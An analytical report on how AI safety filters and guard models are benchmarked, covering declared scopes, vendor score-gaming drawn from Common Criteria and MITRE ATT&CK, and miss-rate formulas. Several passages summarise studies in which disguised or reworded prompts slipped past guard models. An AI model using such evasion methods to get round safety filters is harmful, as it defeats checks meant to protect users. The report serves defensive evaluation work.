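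Patel attributes badly drawn boundaries to product and marketing teams that want to certify as much as possible, and to some consultants who look for the smallest claim a laboratory can evaluate. The review does not estimate how often either happens, and its first-hand evidence comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It names no product whose boundary was too narrow. The review is therefore better evidence of how a vendor's choice of scope can weaken a test than of how many vendors take advantage of this.

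The Common Criteria limits a vendor's choice of scope by setting minimum scopes in Protection Profiles, which list the security requirements for a whole category of products. Under the American rule of "exact conformance", a Security Target has to match its profile requirement by requirement, and the vendor can choose only among options that the profile allows. A 2022 revision added exact conformance to the standard itself.

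A similar profile for general chat filters might require them to cover hate, sexual content, self-harm and weapons, and define each category. Filter A would then score 85.5% however its maker worded the declaration, and Filter B would score 57.5%.

But the vendor still chooses the profile. Patel describes vendors choosing a profile for the market it opens, before checking whether their product meets it. A hate speech detector would fail the general chat profile even if it detected hate speech well, so specialised filters would need their own profiles. With enough profiles, vendors could again pick the most flattering one.

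Profiles also work poorly for products and threats that their writers did not foresee. One profile required network devices to store audit records locally, and the American scheme had to issue a ruling when a product on the market could not do so. Writing a profile for AI classifiers may be even harder. A profile can list the encryption methods a device must support, and an evaluator can test each one, but there is no such list for a classifier because its behaviour is learned. Patel considers it an open question what a profile should require of a classifier.

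A tester can also include unannounced items just outside the declared definitions. In the weapons example, these would show that Filter A, which catches 95% of requests about firearms and explosives, catches only about a third of those about other weapons. A customer who assumed that "weapons" included nerve agents would then know about the gap.

Hidden probes do not change the own-scope score, and a large gap does not prove bad faith, because an honest specialist filter would show one too. The probes are also hard to keep secret. The maker of a hosted filter receives every prompt the tester sends and could train the next version on them. Keeping the probes secret also prevents outsiders from checking their labels.

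### Declaring after seeing the results

A maker can abuse the scope more directly by testing the filter first and then claiming only the threat classes where it did well. This raises the score even if the filter is equally good at everything, because some results will be better by luck. Suppose a filter's true recall is 80% in each of ten classes, and the test has 50 items per class. Chance will typically move each result up or down by about six points. A maker who declares the five best classes will score about 84% on average, but those same classes would average about 80% on a fresh test.

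Vendors change their claims during Common Criteria evaluations. Patel found one Security Target whose boundary was widened in response to the certifier's comments, according to its revision history. Another, from Red Hat, lists requirements removed in one revision and components added in a later one. When a test contradicts a claim, the laboratory stops testing the affected requirements and the vendor amends the Security Target, which then goes back for review. The review makes abuse harder, but a buyer who reads only the final claims won't learn that the product failed an earlier one.

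MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations allow a different kind of second attempt. ATT&CK is MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against computer networks. Since 2019, vendors have been able to enter their detection products in the evaluations, which use simulated attacks modelled on real hacking groups. According to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024), vendors had a day after the detection rounds to change their products' configuration and retest, for example by adding detection rules or collecting more data.

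Some vendors have advertised the results of the retest. On one page, CrowdStrike claims "100% detection" in the 2025 evaluation and explains in a footnote that its detection results come from the run after configuration changes. Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* (2025) also describes its 100% figures as results after configuration changes. The retest shows what a product can do once its vendor has seen the attack and adjusted the settings, so the first run is a better guide to how the product would handle an attack the vendor hasn't seen.

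**Frozen declarations.** To prevent this, a tester can require each maker to submit its declaration, filter version and settings before the test, then score the filter on that declaration regardless of the results. If the maker later finds an honest mistake, the tester can publish a corrected score next to the original.

If the test items are public, a maker can run them privately before its declaration is frozen, see which classes go badly, and leave those out. Freezing therefore works best when makers have not seen the test items. Running the tests in advance also has honest uses. Patel advises vendors to run the published Common Criteria tests on their own products first, because this catches false claims cheaply.

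MITRE keeps part of its ATT&CK Evaluations secret. Lex Crumpton, the evaluations' technical lead, said in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that vendors receive a document about techniques and scope but don't know which techniques MITRE will choose. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025) still calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", because MITRE announces the threat in advance and vendors can adjust their products during the test.

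### Advertising broadly and testing narrowly

A filter's maker could advertise complete protection for AI applications, declare only hate and sexual content as its scope for a test, and put the resulting score of 95% next to the slogan. Each statement might be defensible alone, but together they suggest that the filter stops 95% of all threats.

A vendor can advertise a perfect score that covers only part of what was tested. MITRE (2025) does not rank the products in its ATT&CK Evaluations, so vendors decide which results to promote. After the 2025 evaluations, several of the eleven participants highlighted 100% detection and protection rates within specific categories, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025).

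CrowdStrike (2025) announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* lists seven planned protection tests and explains that MITRE dropped one because it was too hard to tell an attack from legitimate administrative work. The protection figure therefore covers five tests of attacks and one of harmless activity. CrowdStrike disclosed the dropped test, which affected every vendor equally, but a buyer who saw only the headline would not know that the protection figure excludes attacks on the trust settings of login systems.

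Trend Micro claimed full coverage of all major attack steps. For new scenarios involving Docker, a tool for running applications in isolated containers, it claimed only strong detection in the data "observable within our current architecture". This resembles an own-scope score because it describes performance only on what the product could observe. Trend Micro didn't say in the announcement how much of the activity the product could not observe.

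Vendors can also choose what counts as 100%. According to Techzine, only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score in 2023, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft reported 100% coverage on a looser definition. They counted an attack step as covered if the product recorded it, even if it did not raise an alert.

Allie Mellen, an analyst at Forrester, argued after the 2024 round that buyers should not trust claims of 100%. Mellen thought vendors making these claims were probably showing only favourable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in normal use, or treating the exercise as a contest instead of a way to improve. Techzine reports that some vendors in that round used settings that turned harmless background activity into alerts. A security team using those settings would have struggled to find the real threats.

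High detection can hide a problem with false alarms. Techzine reports that Sophos had 100% detection coverage in 2025, but Forrester lists it as one of three vendors whose products blocked harmless activity in the test for false alarms.

The tested product may also be broader than the one a customer buys. In earlier years, most vendors entered a single tool for protecting individual computers, but in 2025 they entered different combinations of tools. Trend Micro, for example, used modules for endpoint, network and cloud security, and another for finding weaknesses in a customer's systems. A customer with only the endpoint module would not have the protection measured in the test. An AI filter's maker could create the same problem by testing a guard model with a separate prompt-injection detector and advertising the combined result under the guard model's name.

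A tester could let filter makers quote their scores only if they print the declared scope next to the score and claim the same scope in their product descriptions. Filter B's maker could then no longer quote its 95% score in an advertisement that lists five threats.

This rule would do little about vague slogans. "Complete protection" names no threat class, so a tester would struggle to show that it contradicts a declaration. The tester also has no power over a maker that stays out of the programme. And printing the scope doesn't ensure that anyone reads it. Security Targets are public documents, but Patel argues that buyers mostly see just the word "certified".

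### Staying out of the test

A maker can avoid a bad result by not entering an evaluation. Participation in the ATT&CK Evaluations fell from 19 vendors in 2024 to 11 in 2025. It had peaked at 30 vendors, which *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) dates to 2023 and Techzine dates to 2022. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were the most prominent absentees in 2025.

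All three gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on new products and its Secure Future Initiative. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on customer projects and its product plans. Palo Alto Networks cited work on its platform. In the same statement, it advertised 100% results from its previous two ATT&CK Evaluations, achieved without configuration changes, and recent awards from other testing organisations.

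Others in the industry gave further explanations in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He also conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard and that its yearly planning forum with vendors had lapsed. Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, said the test had become more demanding because MITRE started counting alerts in 2024 and added cloud systems in 2025.

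Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, was more critical and called the evaluations "vendor theater", arguing that vendors were spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike took part that year and competes with the three companies that did not, but Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made much the same criticism.

None of this shows that a vendor left to avoid a low score. Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne had both done very well in earlier rounds, with SentinelOne detecting 108 of 109 attack steps in 2022. But missing entrants can distort a comparison whatever their reasons for leaving. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack steps in 2024. By 2025 the weaker participants had left, and the average was close to 100%. Some of that rise may reflect a different test or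 better products, but a buyer who saw only the 2025 results could easily conclude that nearly all such products miss very little.

The ATT&CK Evaluations have disclosed smaller gaps in coverage. In the 2021 round, which vendors paid for, MITRE Engenuity reported that 17 of the 29 participants took an optional test of blocking attacks. CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* explains that steps a vendor skipped were marked "N/A" in the results. Buyers could at least see which vendors had not taken the optional tests.

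A tester of AI filters could do the same when a maker withdraws a claim or leaves the programme. If Filter A's maker stopped claiming to cover weapons, the tester would keep that class in the results table and mark it "withdrawn, last result 70%". If the maker left the programme, the tester would keep the filter's last results in the table with their date.

This record would not include makers that never entered, and the risk of a permanent bad result might deter some from entering. A maker could also escape its history by releasing the filter under a new name. The record can't show why a maker withdrew a claim, so the tester should publish any explanation the maker gives.

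Vendors can also move between tests, and a vendor with several to choose from can advertise the one that went best. Poireault reports that Palo Alto Networks, Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a new programme from the British testing company SE Labs. SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have checked them. PIVOT may be a better test, and two of its entrants also took part in MITRE's 2025 round. The ATT&CK Evaluations are continuing too, and the security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would enter the 2026 round.

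Makers of AI filters have less power to stay out of tests, because researchers can download many guard models and test them without the maker's help. Researchers can also test hosted services, as Meta's team did with OpenAI's service and Perspective. But a maker can still decline to declare its filter's scope clearly. The tester then has to infer the scope from the documentation, and the maker can dispute any result it dislikes by saying it never claimed to cover that threat.

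### Claiming too much

Some makers may have the opposite incentive, to overstate their scope. If customers compare filters by the number of threats they list, a longer list helps sell the product, and a format like MITRE's coverage claims doesn't check whether the list is true. An own-scope score penalizes false claims. Filter B's score would fall from 95% to 47% if its maker declared all five classes. Freezing the declaration strengthens this effect, because the maker can't withdraw the three weak classes after seeing the results.

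False claims can be accidental. Patel describes a Security Target that lists twelve combinations of encryption methods for a device that offers only nine. Vendors often make such errors by copying claims from an earlier version, or by writing them from a specification sheet instead of checking the product they ship. Sometimes the feature exists, but the settings required for the certified version turn it off. An AI filter's maker could easily make the same mistakes by reusing an old model card, or by listing a category that the filter almost never flags at its default threshold.

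A test can catch a false claim that a filter covers a class of threat only if it has items for that class. An own-scope score leaves out declared classes with no test items, so a maker who knew the test had none for "election misinformation" or "defamation" could add them to its list without lowering the filter's score. Testers should therefore leave untested claims out of any count of the threats a filter covers.

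## Reporting breadth and depth together

A filter's results need to show both its breadth (how many of the relevant threat classes it covers) and its depth (how well it performs within each one). Many published comparisons lead with an average that mixes the two. A filter that catches 80% of the threats in each of five classes gets the same average as one that catches everything in four classes and nothing in the fifth.

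### Comparisons that lead with an average

GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ranks guard models by average F1. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that the company's Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places, and that the best four scored 86% and 85%. It also quotes IBM researcher Kush Varshney as saying that no other single guard model was as comprehensive. IBM can support that claim with the list of risks the models look for, but not with the 86% score, because forty datasets can contain many versions of the same few threats, and a high average can hide a class that the filter misses completely.

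According to the *GuardBench* software page, users have been able to choose among ten metrics, including the false-alarm rate, since October 2025. None of these metrics breaks down results by threat class.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also leads with an average F1. The company ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the filters in it, but says it did the analysis independently. It used 7,232 prompts from three datasets and weighted the datasets equally. XSTest has 450 prompts and ToxicChat has 5,083, so each XSTest prompt counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

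The average also combines F1 scores that aren't comparable, because about 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are harmful, against 44% in XSTest. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed through, which don't have this problem. It advises customers in high-risk fields to give more weight to recall on their own kinds of harm than to the average. But it doesn't give results by threat class, so those customers can't follow the advice using its figures.

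The average also does not measure how each filter performs on its declared scope. ShieldGemma needs a written policy, and the one Artificial Analysis gave it included fraud, privacy abuse and cyber abuse, which are not among the four harms Google lists. Artificial Analysis disclosed this and published the full policy.

### Comparisons split by category

Guardrails AI, which makes filters itself, publishes the *AI Guardrails Index*. The index names the best filter in each of six categories, including jailbreaks, personal data and content moderation, and gives no overall average. A specialized filter can therefore win its category without being marked down for the others. But an operator can't tell from a list of six different winners how any of them would do in the other five categories.

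In the testing software that the French AI safety centre CeSIA describes in *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*, each filter has a "usage" label for the tasks it supports. The label is an explicit declaration of scope, but a very coarse one, because the only two tasks are content moderation and jailbreak detection. Whoever adds the filter to the software provides the label, and they may not be the filter's maker.

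Even this simple split affects which kind of filter looks best. Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised content filters caught about 95% of harmful material, roughly the same as the leading general models, and ran five to ten times faster. The general models caught more jailbreaks but cost 10 to 50 times as much. An average over both tasks would hide this difference.

A table split by category still has to distinguish a filter that failed from one whose maker never claimed to cover the threat. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters in eight domains, using more than 100,000 examples based on real safety policies. Azure's service and the smaller ShieldGemma model both have an F1 of 0.00 in finance, but neither Microsoft nor Google lists financial harms among these filters' content categories. A bank can learn from the zeros that these filters would not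 help it, but the table doesn't mark the threats as undeclared, so a reader could easily conclude that the filters were broken.

### What a dash can hide

Some testers use a dash instead of a zero, but a dash can be ambiguous. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Singapore's government technology agency built for the languages used there. The paper compares it with other filters category by category and uses a dash for "unsupported or zero-positive categories". A dash can therefore mean either that a filter doesn't cover the threat or that the test has no examples of it.

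In the results for SimpleSafetyTests, a small set of harmful prompts, Google's Model Armor service, for example, has the same dash for hate speech and self-harm, but for different reasons. According to the mapping that Tan and colleagues published, Model Armor covers hate speech, but SimpleSafetyTests has no hate speech prompts. The test does have self-harm prompts, but Model Armor has no matching category. An operator worried about hate speech should therefore look for another test of Model Armor, while one worried about self-harm should look for another filter.

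Other dashes fit neither explanation. On RabakBench, LionGuard 2 has a dash for the more severe level of hate speech. The filter's own taxonomy includes that level, and all five rival filters have scores for it, so the test must contain examples. Perhaps LionGuard 2 never flagged anything at that level, in which case the dash stands for a complete failure.

A low score can also mislead when a filter doesn't claim to cover the category being tested. Llama Guard 4 has no category for insults, so Tan and colleagues matched "insults" in RabakBench to Llama Guard's defamation category, and its F1 for insults was 3%. Marking that score "undeclared" would have been more informative than reporting the 3% alone.

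### Rules for comparing scores

Mozilla.ai maintains a registry of filter scores with stricter rules. Its *Benchmarks & Model Cards* page explains that the software treats two scores as comparable only if five things match:

- the version of the dataset
- the mapping from its labels to the filter's categories
- the metric
- the rule for setting the filter's threshold
- the software that ran the test

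A missing score appears as a dash, never as zero. The registry also marks results where the filter trained on the test data.

The *WildGuard* page, for example, puts a warning sign next to the filter's highest F1, 0.96, which is on a dataset it was trained on. Its F1 on three other datasets is between 0.81 and 0.86. Its false-alarm rate is 1.2% on the harmless prompts in XSTest but 78.9% on those in another dataset, OR-Bench. If one maker reported false alarms on XSTest and a rival used OR-Bench, their rates would not be comparable, so makers need to test their filters on the same harmless prompts.

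The rules depend on the quality of the records behind them. The WildGuard page lists the version of every dataset as "unspecified". If someone tested another filter on a different version and also left it unspecified, the two scores would appear to come from the same version. The page also gives no sample sizes. A rate of 78.9% could be 15 out of 19 or 750 out of 950, and the second would be much stronger evidence. The registry marks missing scores with a dash but doesn't give the reason they are missing.

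### Why depth needs its own test

A filter can have high recall on a threat class because it detects the threat, or because the test resembles its training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried to separate these two explanations by testing ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones.

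Accuracy counts harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that rarely flags anything would do much better on the public set. The larger Llama Guard 3 model's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, almost entirely because the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that the model caught 21% to 22% of the harmful prompts in the public set and 19% to 27% in the new one.

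The mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The same calculation gives a recall of about 90% on the public harmful prompts and 29% to 36% on the new ones. Young suspects that the model had seen some of the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also a different kind of attack, which Young wrote to evade filters. In one, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the vendor database. A filter's maker might reasonably say that this question is outside the filter's declared scope, or harmless without more context, so the drop partly reflects the filter's breadth.

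A cleaner test of depth keeps the threat the same and changes only the wording. Kang and colleagues did this with harmful items that five leading filters had all caught. They added text designed to mislead the filters, such as false instructions or a distracting reasoning task, and retested the filters. WildGuard missed 20% of the altered items on average, and IBM's Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%. Recall on the original items would not have shown this difference, because all five filters had caught every one.

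In Young's study, by contrast, a Granite Guardian model of the same size had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 points. That result may be misleading. The model correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, which leaves about 38% where Young's software apparently found no clear verdict. In 11% of its responses, the model answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. The two studies also changed the prompts in different ways, so testers should describe their changes when they report a depth score.

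Breadth and depth can move in opposite directions as a filter develops. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Llama Guard on 23 risks drawn from Instagram's policies. The average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, with a large gain on misinformation. On hate speech, however, F1 fell from 0.78 in the third version to 0.73 in the fourth, so the rising average would have misled a customer who upgraded for better hate speech detection. The average F1 across all 19 filters tested also varied between risks, from 0.72 on hate speech to 0.27 on people misrepresenting their identity.

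### Estimating what gets through

An operator can turn a table of results into an estimate of how much harmful material a filter will miss. Let p(c) be the share of the operator's harmful traffic that belongs to threat class c, and r(c) the filter's recall on that class. The expected share missed is

Σ p(c) × (1 − r(c))

The shares must add up to 1, and the sum includes every class the operator faces, whether or not the filter's maker declared it.

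Filter A covers all five classes in the earlier example, while Filter B's maker declares only hate and sexual content. Suppose an operator could add Filter D, a specialist that catches 97% of prompt injections and nothing else. If prompt injection makes up 60% of the harmful traffic and the other four classes 10% each, Filter A misses

0.10 × (4% + 4% + 20% + 30%) + 0.60 × 42% = 31%

Filters B and D together miss

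0.10 × (5% + 5% + 70% + 90%) + 0.60 × 3% = 18.8%

This assumes that the operator blocks anything either filter flags, and that Filter B catches no injections that Filter D misses. The result reverses if all five classes are equally common:

| Share of harmful traffic missed | 60% prompt injection | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 31.0% | 20.0% |
| Filters B and D | 18.8% | 34.6% |
| Filters A and D | 7.6% | 12.2% |

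Filter A with Filter D is the best of the three combinations in both cases, even though A's own-scope score is only 80%, compared with 95% for B and 97% for D. Most of what B and D miss is self-harm and weapons content, which neither maker claims to cover. In the first case, that content makes up 16 of the 18.8 points they miss.

The formula counts every miss equally, so an operator who considers a missed weapons request worse than a missed insult should give weapons requests more weight. It also assumes that the traffic stays the same, but attackers who discover that B and D miss 90% of weapons requests may send more of them. An operator facing determined attackers should therefore also look at each filter's worst class, which for Filter A has a 42% miss rate.

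### False alarms from combined filters

Adding a filter can reduce misses, but it can also block more harmless requests. If two filters have false-alarm rates of f₁ and f₂ on the same harmless items, the combined rate is at least the larger of the two and at most f₁ + f₂, which it reaches when the filters never flag the same harmless item.

Suppose Filter A has a false-alarm rate of 3%, and Filters B and D each have a rate of 2%. An operator receives 100,000 requests a day, including 1,000 harmful ones, 60% of which are prompt injections. Compared with Filter A, B and D together would let through 122 fewer harmful requests a day but could block up to 990 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is for the operator compared with a false alarm.

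NVIDIA measured how combining its own filters affected detection and speed. The first filter raised the share of policy violations detected from 75% to 83% and added about half a second of delay. Further filters raised detection towards 99% with little extra delay, but output slowed from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens (pieces of words) per second. An operator would also need the false-alarm rate at each stage to decide how many filters to use.

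### Results with an untested class

If a test has no items for one class, the operator can only calculate a range for the expected share of harmful traffic missed, because the filter might catch everything in that class or nothing. The width of the range is the untested class's share of harmful traffic.

Suppose the test had no weapons items:

| Share of harmful traffic missed | 60% prompt injection | Equal shares |
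|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 28% to 38% | 14% to 34% |
| Filters B and D | 9.8% to 19.8% | 16.6% to 36.6% |

When prompt injection makes up 60% of the traffic, Filters B and D are better than Filter A even if they miss every weapons request and A catches every one, so the operator can choose without another test. With equal shares, the ranges overlap and the operator needs weapons results first.

Treating the missing result as zero would give only the top of each range, and leaving the class out of the average would mean assuming that the filter does as well on weapons as on everything else. If a table uses the same dash for "undeclared" and "untested", the operator can't tell which classes have no results, which makes the range hard to calculate.

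### A minimum report

A tester can fit the information an operator needs into two short tables, published with the declaration that each maker froze before the test.

Here is an example for Filters A and B. It adds defamation, which Filter A's maker declares but the test doesn't include. The tester decided beforehand to count recall below 70% on a declared class as a failure.

| Threat class | Harmful items | Filter A recall | Filter B recall |
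|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 100 | 96% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 100 | 96% | 95% |
| Self-harm | 100 | 80% | 30% (undeclared) |
| Weapons | 100 | 70% | 10% (undeclared) |
| Prompt injection | 100 | 58% (failed) | 5% (undeclared) |
| Defamation | 0 | Untested | Untested (undeclared) |

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth on the six-class list | 6 of 6 declared, 5 tested | 2 of 6 declared, both tested |
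| Own-scope recall | 80% over 5 classes | 95% over 2 classes |
| Common-scope recall (hate and sexual content) | 96% | 95% |
| Still caught after rewording, out of 184 items both filters caught | 129 (70%) | 166 (90%) |
| False alarms on the same 1,000 harmless items | 30 (3%) | 20 (2%) |

The row for reworded items measures depth. The two filters score almost equally on the original hate and sexual content, but Filter B scores much higher on the reworded versions. An operator who needs only those two classes and expects users to try to evade the filter should probably choose Filter B. The common-scope scores alone give no reason to prefer it.

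Readers need sample sizes to judge how precise the figures are. Filter A barely passes on weapons, catching 70 of 100 items, but its true recall could plausibly be from 60% to 78%. Its failure on prompt injection is clearer, since the plausible range is about 48% to 67%.

Breadth also depends on the list the tester uses. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* page divides filters into nine broad categories. It puts hate under toxicity, and sexual content, self-harm and weapons under content safety. On that list, Filter A would cover three of nine categories and Filter B two, so they would look almost equally broad. Filter B would also get credit for content safety even though it misses most self-harm and weapons content. A tester should choose a list detailed enough to show gaps like these, and name the list and its version.

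### The case for a single number

Many buyers won't read two tables for every filter, and if the tester doesn't publish an overall score, someone else may calculate a worse one. A more substantial argument for an overall score starts from the view of Mariaccia and colleagues that detecting misuse is a general ability, not a set of separate tasks, because chatbots may face completely new kinds of harmful content. On that view, a filter's average over many different threats is some evidence of how it will handle a new one.

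But in their own results, some attack detectors caught most disguised requests and almost no plain ones, so a good score on one kind of threat can be a poor guide to performance on another. An average over five classes also depends on which five the tester picked.

If a tester publishes one number, the expected share of harmful traffic missed is better than average F1 or the own-scope score. It includes undeclared threats, and it doesn't change with the number of harmless items in the test. The tester should print the assumed traffic and the false-alarm rate beside it, and let readers enter their own traffic shares. CeSIA's leaderboard already lets users change the weights for detection, false alarms, speed and cost.

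Sometimes the most useful number is the point at which the filters' ranking changes. If the other four classes are equally common, Filters B and D each miss less than Filter A once prompt injection exceeds about 42% of harmful traffic. Under that assumption, an operator who knows only that most attacks on its system are prompt injections can choose B or D over A.
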